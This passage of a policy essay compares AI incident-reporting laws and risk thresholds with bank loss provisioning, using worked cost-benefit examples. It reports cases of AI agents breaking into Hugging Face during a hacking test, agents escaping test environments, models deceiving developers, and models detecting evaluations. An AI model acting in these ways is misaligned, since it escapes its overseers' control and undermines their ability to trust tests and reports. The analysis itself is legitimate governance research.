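| Reportable incident | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Serious cybersecurity breach; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
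| Assessment beforehand | Large developers publish a summary by release and regularly report risks from internal use | Same as California | Full assessment, including the probability and severity of harm, before release |
| Duty after an incident | Report it | Report it | Report it, investigate it and, if it undermines the safety case, update the risk assessment |
| Duty to stop or add safeguards | Only what the company's own framework requires | Only what the company's own framework requires | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable |

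In both states, harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

Suppose criminals set the hospital model from the earlier example to work, and it shuts down several hospitals on its own. Forty patients die, and the damage comes to $900 million. The developer would probably have nothing to report in California or New York, because both figures are below the limits and the model did what its users wanted. Eleven more deaths would make the same attack reportable. In the EU, the developer would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack had irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.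 (The AI Act has separate but similar deadlines for AI systems in high-risk uses, which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes.)

It is unclear whether California law would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if its agents had used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied.

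The deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so they would not have sped up disclosure of the OpenAI incidents that the company took months to discover. New York's wording is the strictest. Its 72-hour period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal finding.

### When a company has to stop

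California's Office of Emergency Services must review each incident report and may pass it on to other parts of government. SB 53 does not let the office order a company to change or withdraw a model. In New York, the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department may also pass the reports on.

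Both laws nevertheless require a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. If the framework requires a pause at some threshold and the company carries on, the state's attorney general can sue. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its implied commitment to pause.

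The fines are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. If delaying a model loses a company $10 million a day in sales, releasing it ten days too early gains $100 million and risks a $1 million fine. The company might worry more about bad publicity from the lawsuit than about the fine. These fines apply only to large developers, although developers below the revenue limit must also report incidents.

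Neither law sets a level of risk at which a company must act. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that chooses the lowest risk estimate it can defend probably complies with this rule, and banks have similar discretion over their loss forecasts.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment repealed that version and left out the ban. The amended law forbids large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's capabilities. The penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day.

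The EU's Code goes further than either state. A company that signs it estimates the probability and severity of each risk and compares the result with criteria set in advance, adding a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary, and repeat the assessment. It must also do this if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, so a forecast can trigger the duty before a model has the dangerous ability.

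A company must also redo its risk assessment and update its report to the EU's AI Office if a serious incident or a near miss materially undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable. This sensibly combines observed harm and estimated risk as triggers, but the company decides at each step. It can also express its estimates in words such as "moderate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a model has passed a limit.

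The European Commission can intervene when it disagrees with a developer's risk assessment. Under *Article 93*, it may request safeguards if its own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about large-scale risk. It may also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission does not have to use these powers, and it needs experts who can challenge a developer's assessment. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

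### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Laws triggered by incidents need criteria for which incidents should count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases.

An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the rules' scope. Theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control, or help with weapons of mass destruction leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. For other incidents, the assessor considers whether the case belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, and whether it crosses borders or is irreversible. A near miss that reveals a wider weakness leads to an alert.

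Five of the ten cases qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an obvious role, such as a spying campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. They also worked for a near miss on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens.

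The researchers designed the criteria and assessed the cases themselves. They did not measure whether independent assessors would apply the criteria the same way, and they acknowledge that others might make some of the judgement calls differently.

One of their own cases suggests that this is likely. Users of the chatbot Grok created non-consensual sexualised images of real people, including children, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The researchers treated the images as one incident, which they say reaches level 4 or 5 in aggregate, and escalated it. But they also report that the incident scored only level 3 in each category of harm, and that the criteria have no rule for combining categories. Escalation on grounds of severity starts at level 4, so another assessor could have followed the same written rules and not escalated the case.

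The study also finds that existing laws would miss some incidents because most of their triggers require confirmed harm. A developer that discovers that its weights were stolen, for example, usually cannot see what the thief does with them. International health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to report even a single case. Gomez and colleagues found only one comparable trigger in SB 53, the one for models that deceive their developers.

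The gap in California is wider than they suggest, because SB 53 requires weight theft to be reported only if someone dies or is injured. They quote the law as also covering theft that results in property damage, but the words about property are in the chapter that protects whistleblowers.

Assessing incidents one at a time can miss many small harms that add up to a large one. EU rules already require financial firms to assess computer failures together when they have the same cause. Some legal tests are also too vague to apply quickly. A developer with only days to report an incident can't easily work out whether its model has led to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

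Ongoing harm is even harder to fit into a law about incidents. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A law that counts this as an incident would always be triggered, while one that doesn't would miss the problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate if losses exceed a set tolerance. For example, an AI company might have to report if the share of such users rose from 0.07% to 0.1%.

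This would at least detect sudden deterioration. But a harm that was already serious when measurement began would count as normal. Companies also define these harms differently, so each would in effect set its own baseline until there were common definitions.

Better criteria would not help with incidents that developers cannot see. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found these campaigns.

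The criteria can also exclude a developer's failure. In one of the three discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The researchers discarded the case because AI had not caused the attack. A law limited to harm caused by AI would not cover such a warning either.

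### An order without a published threshold

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. No published rule had specified an ability, incident or risk estimate that would lead to such an order.

An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

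A government with this much discretion can act quickly and respond to dangers that no threshold covers. But developers cannot prepare safeguards for a limit they don't know about, and outsiders can't easily judge whether officials are responding to a real danger or whether they would treat a competitor's model the same way. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government was still withholding details in early November.

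Under the legal triggers in California and Europe, the developer decides whether a model is too dangerous. In this case the government decided, but it did not commit to a standard either. By contrast, bank supervisors who relaxed their rules in 2020 published the terms.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Courts can also act on harm after it happens. On 16 November, about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

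This is an incident trigger, since there would have been no such case without the break-in. But the argument about foreseeability concerns what OpenAI should have expected beforehand, so its earlier judgement that the test did not need closer monitoring could matter a great deal, even though no rule required it to estimate the risk in dollars.

The prospect of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. It may also make them reluctant to write down high estimates of risk that a court could later read. SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to keep quiet about risk, because they must summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Its duties add to those in other laws, so a company that files every report on time can still be liable for harm.

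Liability is least effective against the worst outcomes. A developer might be able to compensate a company whose servers its agents broke into, but it could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI had changed its monitoring long before California sued, and the court has not yet decided whether the company is liable.

### What the proposals of late 2026 would add

Three proposals from November and December would give governments more information or more power before a disaster. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Governments could also block risky training. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

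*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. It treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own risk management and public bodies checking their claims. It recommends that the state build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

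Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for laws that set out in advance what governments may do if a capability becomes too dangerous for companies to control alone. Governments would start with milder measures, such as requiring information and more testing, and could go as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power.

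| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who would decide | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A risky training run, or a much stronger model | Government, for risky training | A block on training, or a wait before the model helps build its successor |
| Singer and colleagues | Incident reports and risk assessments under SB 53 | Companies, with public bodies checking their claims | Better evidence for future rules |
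| Microsoft | A model at the frontier, or a more dangerous or autonomous capability | Government | Compulsory testing, then gradually stronger limits |

Amodei's waiting period is the most automatic of these measures, because the delay would not depend on an estimate of harm once a model counts as much stronger. Someone would still have to decide what "much stronger" means, and developers would have reason to release models just below that threshold. Microsoft's graduated measures would reduce this incentive but give officials more discretion about when to take the next step.

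Microsoft proposes treating incidents differently from existing laws. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, while governments would set up a protected way to share near misses and other warning signs. Companies might share more if their reports could not be used against them. Such a system is meant to collect warnings like OpenAI's near misses in May and June 2026, but it would have helped only if someone at the company had recognised their importance.

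### Do such rules favour incumbents?

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that suit them. Large companies can spread the cost of tests, lawyers and embedded evaluators over billions of dollars in sales, while a new competitor may have to pay for them before it has sold anything. Microsoft also wants governments to build on practices already emerging in the industry, which would suit the companies that developed them.

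The existing state laws largely avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The problem is bigger in Europe, where the threshold is 10²⁵ training operations. The Code's drafting chairs wrote the safety chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it or add other criteria, such as capabilities. The Code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways.

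The objection applies less to a waiting period. If only the strongest models have to wait, the delay mainly sets back the leading companies and gives their competitors time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if it also applied to challengers whose models were just reaching the frontier. Compulsory testing could harm newcomers more, especially if government testers had a long queue. An advocate's commercial interest is a good reason to examine a rule's details, but it doesn't show whether the rule would reduce risk.

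None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. SB 53 itself may change sooner. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of which models and developers it covers. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

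## Weighing late action against false alarms

A rule that lets a company or government act before a disaster will sometimes make it act when no disaster was coming. Waiting for harm avoids these false alarms, but someone has to suffer the first disaster. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the safeguard costs and how well it works. The figures in the examples below are illustrative.

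### The break-even probability

Suppose criminals could use a developer's model for a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage and would not otherwise happen. The developer can add monitoring and identity checks that would prevent half of such attacks. They cost $20 million a month, including lost sales. If p is the probability of an attack in any month without these safeguards, the expected monthly costs to society are:

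without the safeguards: p × $10 billion

with the safeguards: $20 million + 0.5 × p × $10 billion

The developer should act if the second figure is lower, which gives a simple rule:

act if effectiveness × probability × severity > cost

Here the two sides are equal when p is 0.4% a month, or about 4.7% a year. The developer only needs to know whether the probability is above this break-even level.

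The legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) uses the same objective in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, minimising the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. In his model, a company should keep adding precautions until another dollar spent prevents only a dollar of expected harm. Each safeguard in a package should therefore be assessed separately. Suppose the monitoring costs $5 million and prevents 40% of attacks, while the identity checks cost $15 million and prevent another 10%. At a risk of 0.4% a month, the package just breaks even. But the monitoring prevents $16 million of expected harm and the identity checks only $4 million, so the developer should add the monitoring alone. A capability threshold that requires the full package at once would also require the identity checks, which cost more than the harm they prevent.

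The break-even probability changes a great deal with the other inputs:

| Assumption | Break-even probability per month |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4% |
| The safeguards prevent only 10% of attacks | 2% |
| An attack would do $1 billion of damage | 4% |
| An attack would do $100 billion of damage | 0.04% |
| The developer instead pauses, which costs $1 billion a month and prevents every attack | 10% |

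The same estimate of risk can therefore justify monitoring but not a pause. However, the rule also lets analysts justify almost any precaution with a probability too small for anyone to check, as long as they assume a large enough disaster.

### What an incident-free record can prove

If the risk of an attack is 0.4% a month, the chance of a year without one is 0.996¹², or about 95%. A first year without an attack is therefore very weak evidence that the developer can do without the safeguards.

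To rule out a risk of 0.4% with 95% confidence, the developer needs a record so long that it would have had only a 5% chance of staying clean at that level of risk. Solving 0.996ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 750 months, or more than 62 years. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event's probability is roughly 3/n. (It works well when n is above about 30.)

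The calculation assumes that the months are independent and equally risky, which they would not be. Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6 nine months after it released Claude Opus 4, and a clean record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Pooling the records of ten developers would cut the wait to 75 months, but those records would not be independent either, because criminals can use the same trick on several companies' models.

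A developer can reasonably decide with less than 95% confidence. Suppose it considers a risk of 1% a month and a risk of 0.1% a month equally likely. The average, 0.55%, is above the break-even level, so it should add the safeguards. A year without incidents would lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 47%. The average would fall to the break-even level after about 77 months without incidents, which is more than six years but much sooner than 750 months.

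People often read too much into a clean record. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Yet nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch.

### When waiting for incidents works

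Incident data are much more useful when the harm is small and frequent. Suppose an AI agent that manages customers' files sometimes deletes the wrong ones. It performs a million tasks a month, and each mistake costs a customer $2,000. The developer could have a second model check every deletion, which would cost $200,000 a month and prevent 80% of the mistakes. The check breaks even at 125 mistakes a month, or one in 8,000 tasks.

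In its first week the agent performs 250,000 tasks and customers report 75 mistakes. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 240 and 380 mistakes a month, so the check is clearly worth its cost. If there had been no mistakes, the question would have been settled in less than a day. By then the agent would have performed 24,000 tasks, enough to rule out a rate of one mistake in 8,000.

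Waiting a week for this evidence costs customers about $120,000 in mistakes that the check would have prevented, and saves the developer $50,000. The developer can compensate the customers and then add the check. An incident trigger is sensible here, as long as customers notice the missing files. The developer could also run the check on only half of the tasks at first to measure how well it works, a test nobody can run with a $10 billion attack.

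### What a wrong estimate costs

In the cyberattack example, suppose the developer's risk model estimates a 1% chance of an attack each month, but the true probability is 0.1%. The developer spends $20 million a month expecting to prevent $50 million of harm. It prevents only $5 million on average, so the false alarm wastes $15 million a month.

If the model gives 0.1% but the true risk is 1%, the developer saves $20 million by doing nothing, while society bears $50 million of expected harm that the safeguards would have prevented. The net loss is $30 million a month, twice that of the false alarm. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards if it thinks the higher estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being right.

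These figures favour early action, but they leave out how long a false alarm can last. If nobody removes the unnecessary safeguards for five years, they waste $900 million. If no attack occurred, an AI developer could not tell whether the safeguards had worked or the danger had never existed, so it would need to set a date for reviewing them. By contrast, when US banks overestimated their losses in the spring of 2020, they found out within about a year and released most of the extra allowances.

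### Near misses as evidence

A catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, and some of them happen often enough to be counted. Suppose a developer's agents escape from their test environment six times in a year, or 0.5 times a month, without causing serious harm, and analysts think one escape in 100 would lead to a $10 billion disaster. The estimated risk is then 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5% a month, above the break-even level.

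With only six escapes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 a month, which puts the monthly risk of disaster between 0.2% and 1.1%. This is still far more informative than a year without disasters, which on its own only rules out a monthly risk above 22%.

The figure of one in 100 is the weak point, because six harmless escapes are too few to show how often an escape would end in disaster. With a figure of one in 1,000, the estimated risk would be only 0.05% a month. Investigators can improve the estimate by finding out what stopped each escape from becoming worse. If a second barrier stopped an escape, testers can attack that barrier hundreds of times and count how often it fails. If the agents found nothing valuable only by chance, the next escape could be much worse. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim stopped the intruders, but a victim with weaker defences might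 not have.

A near miss can set off safeguards directly, through an incident trigger, or indirectly, by raising the risk estimate. The direct route is faster, but staff have a reason not to record near misses if every one leads to an expensive pause. A rule could instead require an investigation and a new risk estimate after each near miss, and reserve automatic pauses for the most serious ones.

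### Paying for harm or preventing it

Liability applies only after harm has occurred, although the prospect of paying for it encourages companies to take care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation that applies before harm occurs. The choice between them depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

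Two of these considerations often favour liability. A developer usually knows its own product better than a regulator does. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) adds that a state relying on liability does not have to estimate expected harm, as it would to set a tax on risky activities. Liability can also be cheaper to enforce. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that a negligence rule is cheaper because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs. For example, inspecting 500 companies at $100,000 each would cost $50 million, while investigating only the five that caused harm would cost $5 million, even at $1 million each.

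These arguments are convincing for deleted files, because the customers know whom to sue and the developer can pay. They are much weaker for the cyberattack. In Shavell's model, a company takes less care than it should if it might escape a lawsuit or has too little money to pay for all the harm. Suppose the developer has $2 billion in assets and victims would have a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit against it. It would then expect to pay $1 billion for an attack that does $10 billion of damage. On purely financial grounds, it would add the safeguards only if the monthly risk were above 4%, ten times the break-even level for society.

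The largest developers could pay $10 billion, so this problem is less serious for them except in the worst disasters. But victims might never find out which model the attackers used.

Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot tell how risky each company is, so it sets one standard based on the average. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones spend too little. Combining regulation with liability usually works better, because the regulator can set a lower standard and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. However, if companies expect to pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as if liability did not exist. The most severe AI harms are probably closer to this case.

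Schwartzstein and Shleifer also argue that standards set in advance can encourage innovation. If a new product would benefit society more than its maker, the fear of lawsuits may keep the maker from developing it. A regulator can reduce that fear by setting a safety standard and lowering or removing the liability of companies that meet it. California's SB 53 does not offer developers this protection. Such protection would be bad for the public if the regulator underestimated the risk, because the standard would be too lax and developers would have little reason to exceed it.

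### How much evidence to demand

Some researchers and politicians want AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argues for such a standard when a policy would be "highly committal". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued similarly when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Supporters also stress marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of what people could already do with existing technology.

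The calculation supports part of their case. Marginal risk is the right measure, because only attacks that would not otherwise happen should count towards p. Costly measures also need better evidence. If the risk is either 1% or 0.1% a month, a one-in-three chance that it is 1% is enough to justify safeguards that cost $20 million. For safeguards that cost $48 million, the developer would need to be about 95% sure that the risk is 1%. Safeguards that cost more than $50 million would not be justified even if the developer were certain of the higher figure.

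But requiring 95% certainty before adopting the $20 million safeguards would make sense only if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. In the example, it is half as bad. If observed harm is the only acceptable evidence, nobody can meet the standard for a rare catastrophe until it happens.

Casper and colleagues add that the evidence is biased because companies choose which failures to disclose, researchers study the effects that are easiest to measure, and the industry funds much of the research. They compare some recent calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which emphasised uncertainty to delay regulation. They also note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed links to for-profit companies.

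The tobacco comparison is loose because smoking had already killed a great many people by 1965. The industry was disputing evidence of harm that had occurred, while the dispute over catastrophic AI risk is mostly about harm that has not. The ozone layer is a better parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it, according to the historians Oreskes and Conway, quoted by Casper and colleagues. But any list of warnings that proved right leaves out the false alarms, so it is no guide to how often early warnings should be believed.

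Most usefully, they separate rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how developers do it. The second kind, which they call process regulation, includes registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing limits, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

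In the example, a test that revealed the true risk would be worth $7.5 million a month, even though the test itself prevents no attacks. If the developer knows only that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, adding the safeguards yields an expected net benefit of $7.5 million a month. With the test, it would add them only when the risk was 1%, gaining $30 million half of the time and nothing otherwise. That averages $15 million a month, $7.5 million more than without the test. Real tests are worth less than this perfect one, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

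Casper and colleagues also point out that lawyers commonly advise against putting risks in writing. A duty to assess risks would override that advice. But Casper and colleagues probably understate the costs of such a duty when they call the risk of burdening some companies with unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". If 200 developers each spent $500,000 a year on this paperwork, the total would be $100 million. To justify that cost, the rules would have to lower the annual probability of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, which they may well do.

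Bommasani and his colleagues have since proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect independent researchers. Casper and his colleagues want similar policies. The two groups still disagree mainly about burdensome restrictions aimed at risks for which good evidence may not arrive in time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that it is not meaningful to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. This is a strong objection to treating a figure such as 0.4% as a measurement, but developers still have to decide whether to adopt the $20 million safeguards. A developer that declines them is acting as if the risk were below the break-even level, whether or not it writes down a number.

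### Making an attack less damaging

A safeguard on a model makes harm from that model less likely. Society can also limit the damage from any attack, for example by ensuring that hospitals can keep working when their computers fail. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad range of defences and argue that resilience, which they consider the most neglected, "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what any single developer's safeguards can achieve.

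*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case. As more developers build advanced AI, controlling which systems exist and who has them becomes harder, and restrictions also block beneficial uses. Society can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying their effects. The first two mostly lower the probability of harm in the break-even rule, and the third lowers its severity.

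Suppose hospitals face a 2% monthly risk of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, and one developer's model accounts for 0.4 percentage points of that risk. A national programme of backups and emergency systems costs $30 million a month and cuts the damage from any attack by 20%, which prevents $40 million of expected harm a month. If analysts have overestimated the risk from the model tenfold, the programme still prevents about $33 million, because hospitals also face other attackers. The developer's own safeguards would then cost $20 million and prevent only $2 million of harm. A false alarm about one model therefore reduces the value of the national programme much less than the value of the developer's safeguards.

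The programme also raises the break-even probability for the developer's safeguards from 0.4% to 0.5% a month, because it lowers the damage from an attack to $8 billion. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related harm and how well it can cope and adapt. Using these indicators, a developer might find that the same model needs stronger safeguards in one country than in another.

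Resilience also requires early action, since a hospital has to install its backups before an attack. That work may take years, and the developers whose models add to the risk have little reason to pay for it. Resilience also does less against harms that leave nobody able to recover. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, although they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A six-month delay may have benefits that last long after a model's release if it lets hospitals finish their backups, but it mostly postpones the risk if nobody uses the time.

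## Which findings from banking carry over to AI

The table compares the main banking and AI cases.

| Case | Trigger | Timing | Who decided | What happened at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incurred-loss rule, 2007–2009 | Evidence of a loss event | After outsiders expected the losses | Banks, checked by auditors | Provisions rose steeply during the recession |
| Spanish formula, from 2000 | Making a loan | Years before the losses | The central bank | No jump until the fund ran out |
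| IFRS 9 in the euro area, from 2018 | A significant rise in credit risk | Often just before default, or too late | Banks, checked by auditors and supervisors | A modest jump at stage 2 and another at default |
| Expected-loss rules in the pandemic, 2020 | Worse forecasts | Before most borrowers would have defaulted | Banks, with guidance from supervisors | Provisions surged, lending fell and authorities relaxed capital rules |
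| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | Before any known misuse | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, but a narrower security standard |
| US order, June 2026 | None published | Unknown | US Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | An intrusion by OpenAI's agents | Eight days after it began | OpenAI | OpenAI halted research on many models |
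| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Before release | OpenAI | Work without stricter security stopped |
| AI research threshold, November 2026 | A forecast of faster AI progress | Before Anthropic observed the ability | Anthropic | No pause |

A public body made the decision in only two of these cases. Spain published its formula in advance, while the US government published no standard. In the other cases, the firm bound by the rule decided, though auditors and supervisors checked the banks' work.

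The banking evidence includes tens of millions of loan records, while the AI evidence consists of five cases from a year and a half, involving two companies. Those five cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

### What could play the part of scarce capital

Expected-loss rules can amplify a recession because banks that run short of capital lend less. An AI trigger normally has the opposite effect, because a developer that expects more harm adds safeguards, which reduce the risk. AI triggers would amplify risk only if developers ran short of some resource other than capital.

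The most plausible candidate is a developer's lead over its competitors. A company with a six-month lead can spend two months on safeguards and stay ahead, but a company with a one-month lead cannot. If several companies are close together, they will all be short of time at once, possibly just as their models become dangerous.

Anthropic's policy is to delay development if it has a model that crosses its AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' protection if all of them can make such an argument. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. The policy resembles the practice of the banks that provisioned as much as they could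 afford.

Competition can also lower the risk estimates themselves. Suppose two developers have similar models, and releasing either would add one percentage point to the annual risk of a major attack. If each assumes that the other will release its model anyway, each can conclude that its own release adds almost nothing. Both then release their models, and the public faces the full one-point increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems in the baseline could make every company reckless in this way.

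There is little evidence that competition has loosened safeguards so far. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 because it expected the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace, but it wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". There is also some evidence to the contrary. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. OpenAI also paused training in 2026, despite what it describes as a competitive disadvantage.

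An incident could also make developers tighten safeguards all at once. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped much of its research, at what it calls "great cost". Some safety research probably stopped too, since OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure systems first. A sudden halt can therefore delay work that would make later models safer, much as a bank short of capital may turn away creditworthy borrowers.

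A halt at every developer would be more serious than a halt at one. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, its customers could still buy models from other companies. They could not if an incident exposed a flaw common to all leading models, and by then hospitals and banks might depend on those models. No general halt has happened, though in the summer of 2026 other companies searched their records for similar incidents and Anthropic slowed some training.

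AI developers may well relax their precautions when nothing goes wrong and tighten them together after something does, as banks did, but one rewritten policy and one cluster of incidents are not enough to establish such a cycle. The cycle is so harmful in banking because the response to a risk increases the risk. That feedback is much weaker in AI.

### Whether developers under pressure declare later

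Banks with little capital headroom made smaller provisions than other banks for the same borrower. If this carries over to AI, developers with more to lose from crossing a threshold will take longer than other developers to declare that they have crossed it.

Anthropic's record partly fits. It declared that its AI research threshold had been crossed only after dropping the most burdensome consequences. It had also changed the definition in July 2026. Version 3.4 of its policy specifies that steady AI progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The change is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it ruled out one way of crossing the threshold. In October 2024, the company had already downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it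 would prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not need those safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says, less generously, that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

OpenAI is a partial counterexample, since it declared Astra to be at the Critical level even though this was expensive. But some critics think it should have declared that level sooner, for the models that broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, who both thought those models seemed to meet the Critical definition. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this.

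The definition leaves room for disagreement about whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target and whether the attack was new. *The Calculus of Expected Loss* (2012) predicted a similar problem with IFRS 9. Bank regulators had defined default in detail, down to the number of days overdue, but the guidance on what counted as a "significant increase in credit risk" was open to many interpretations.

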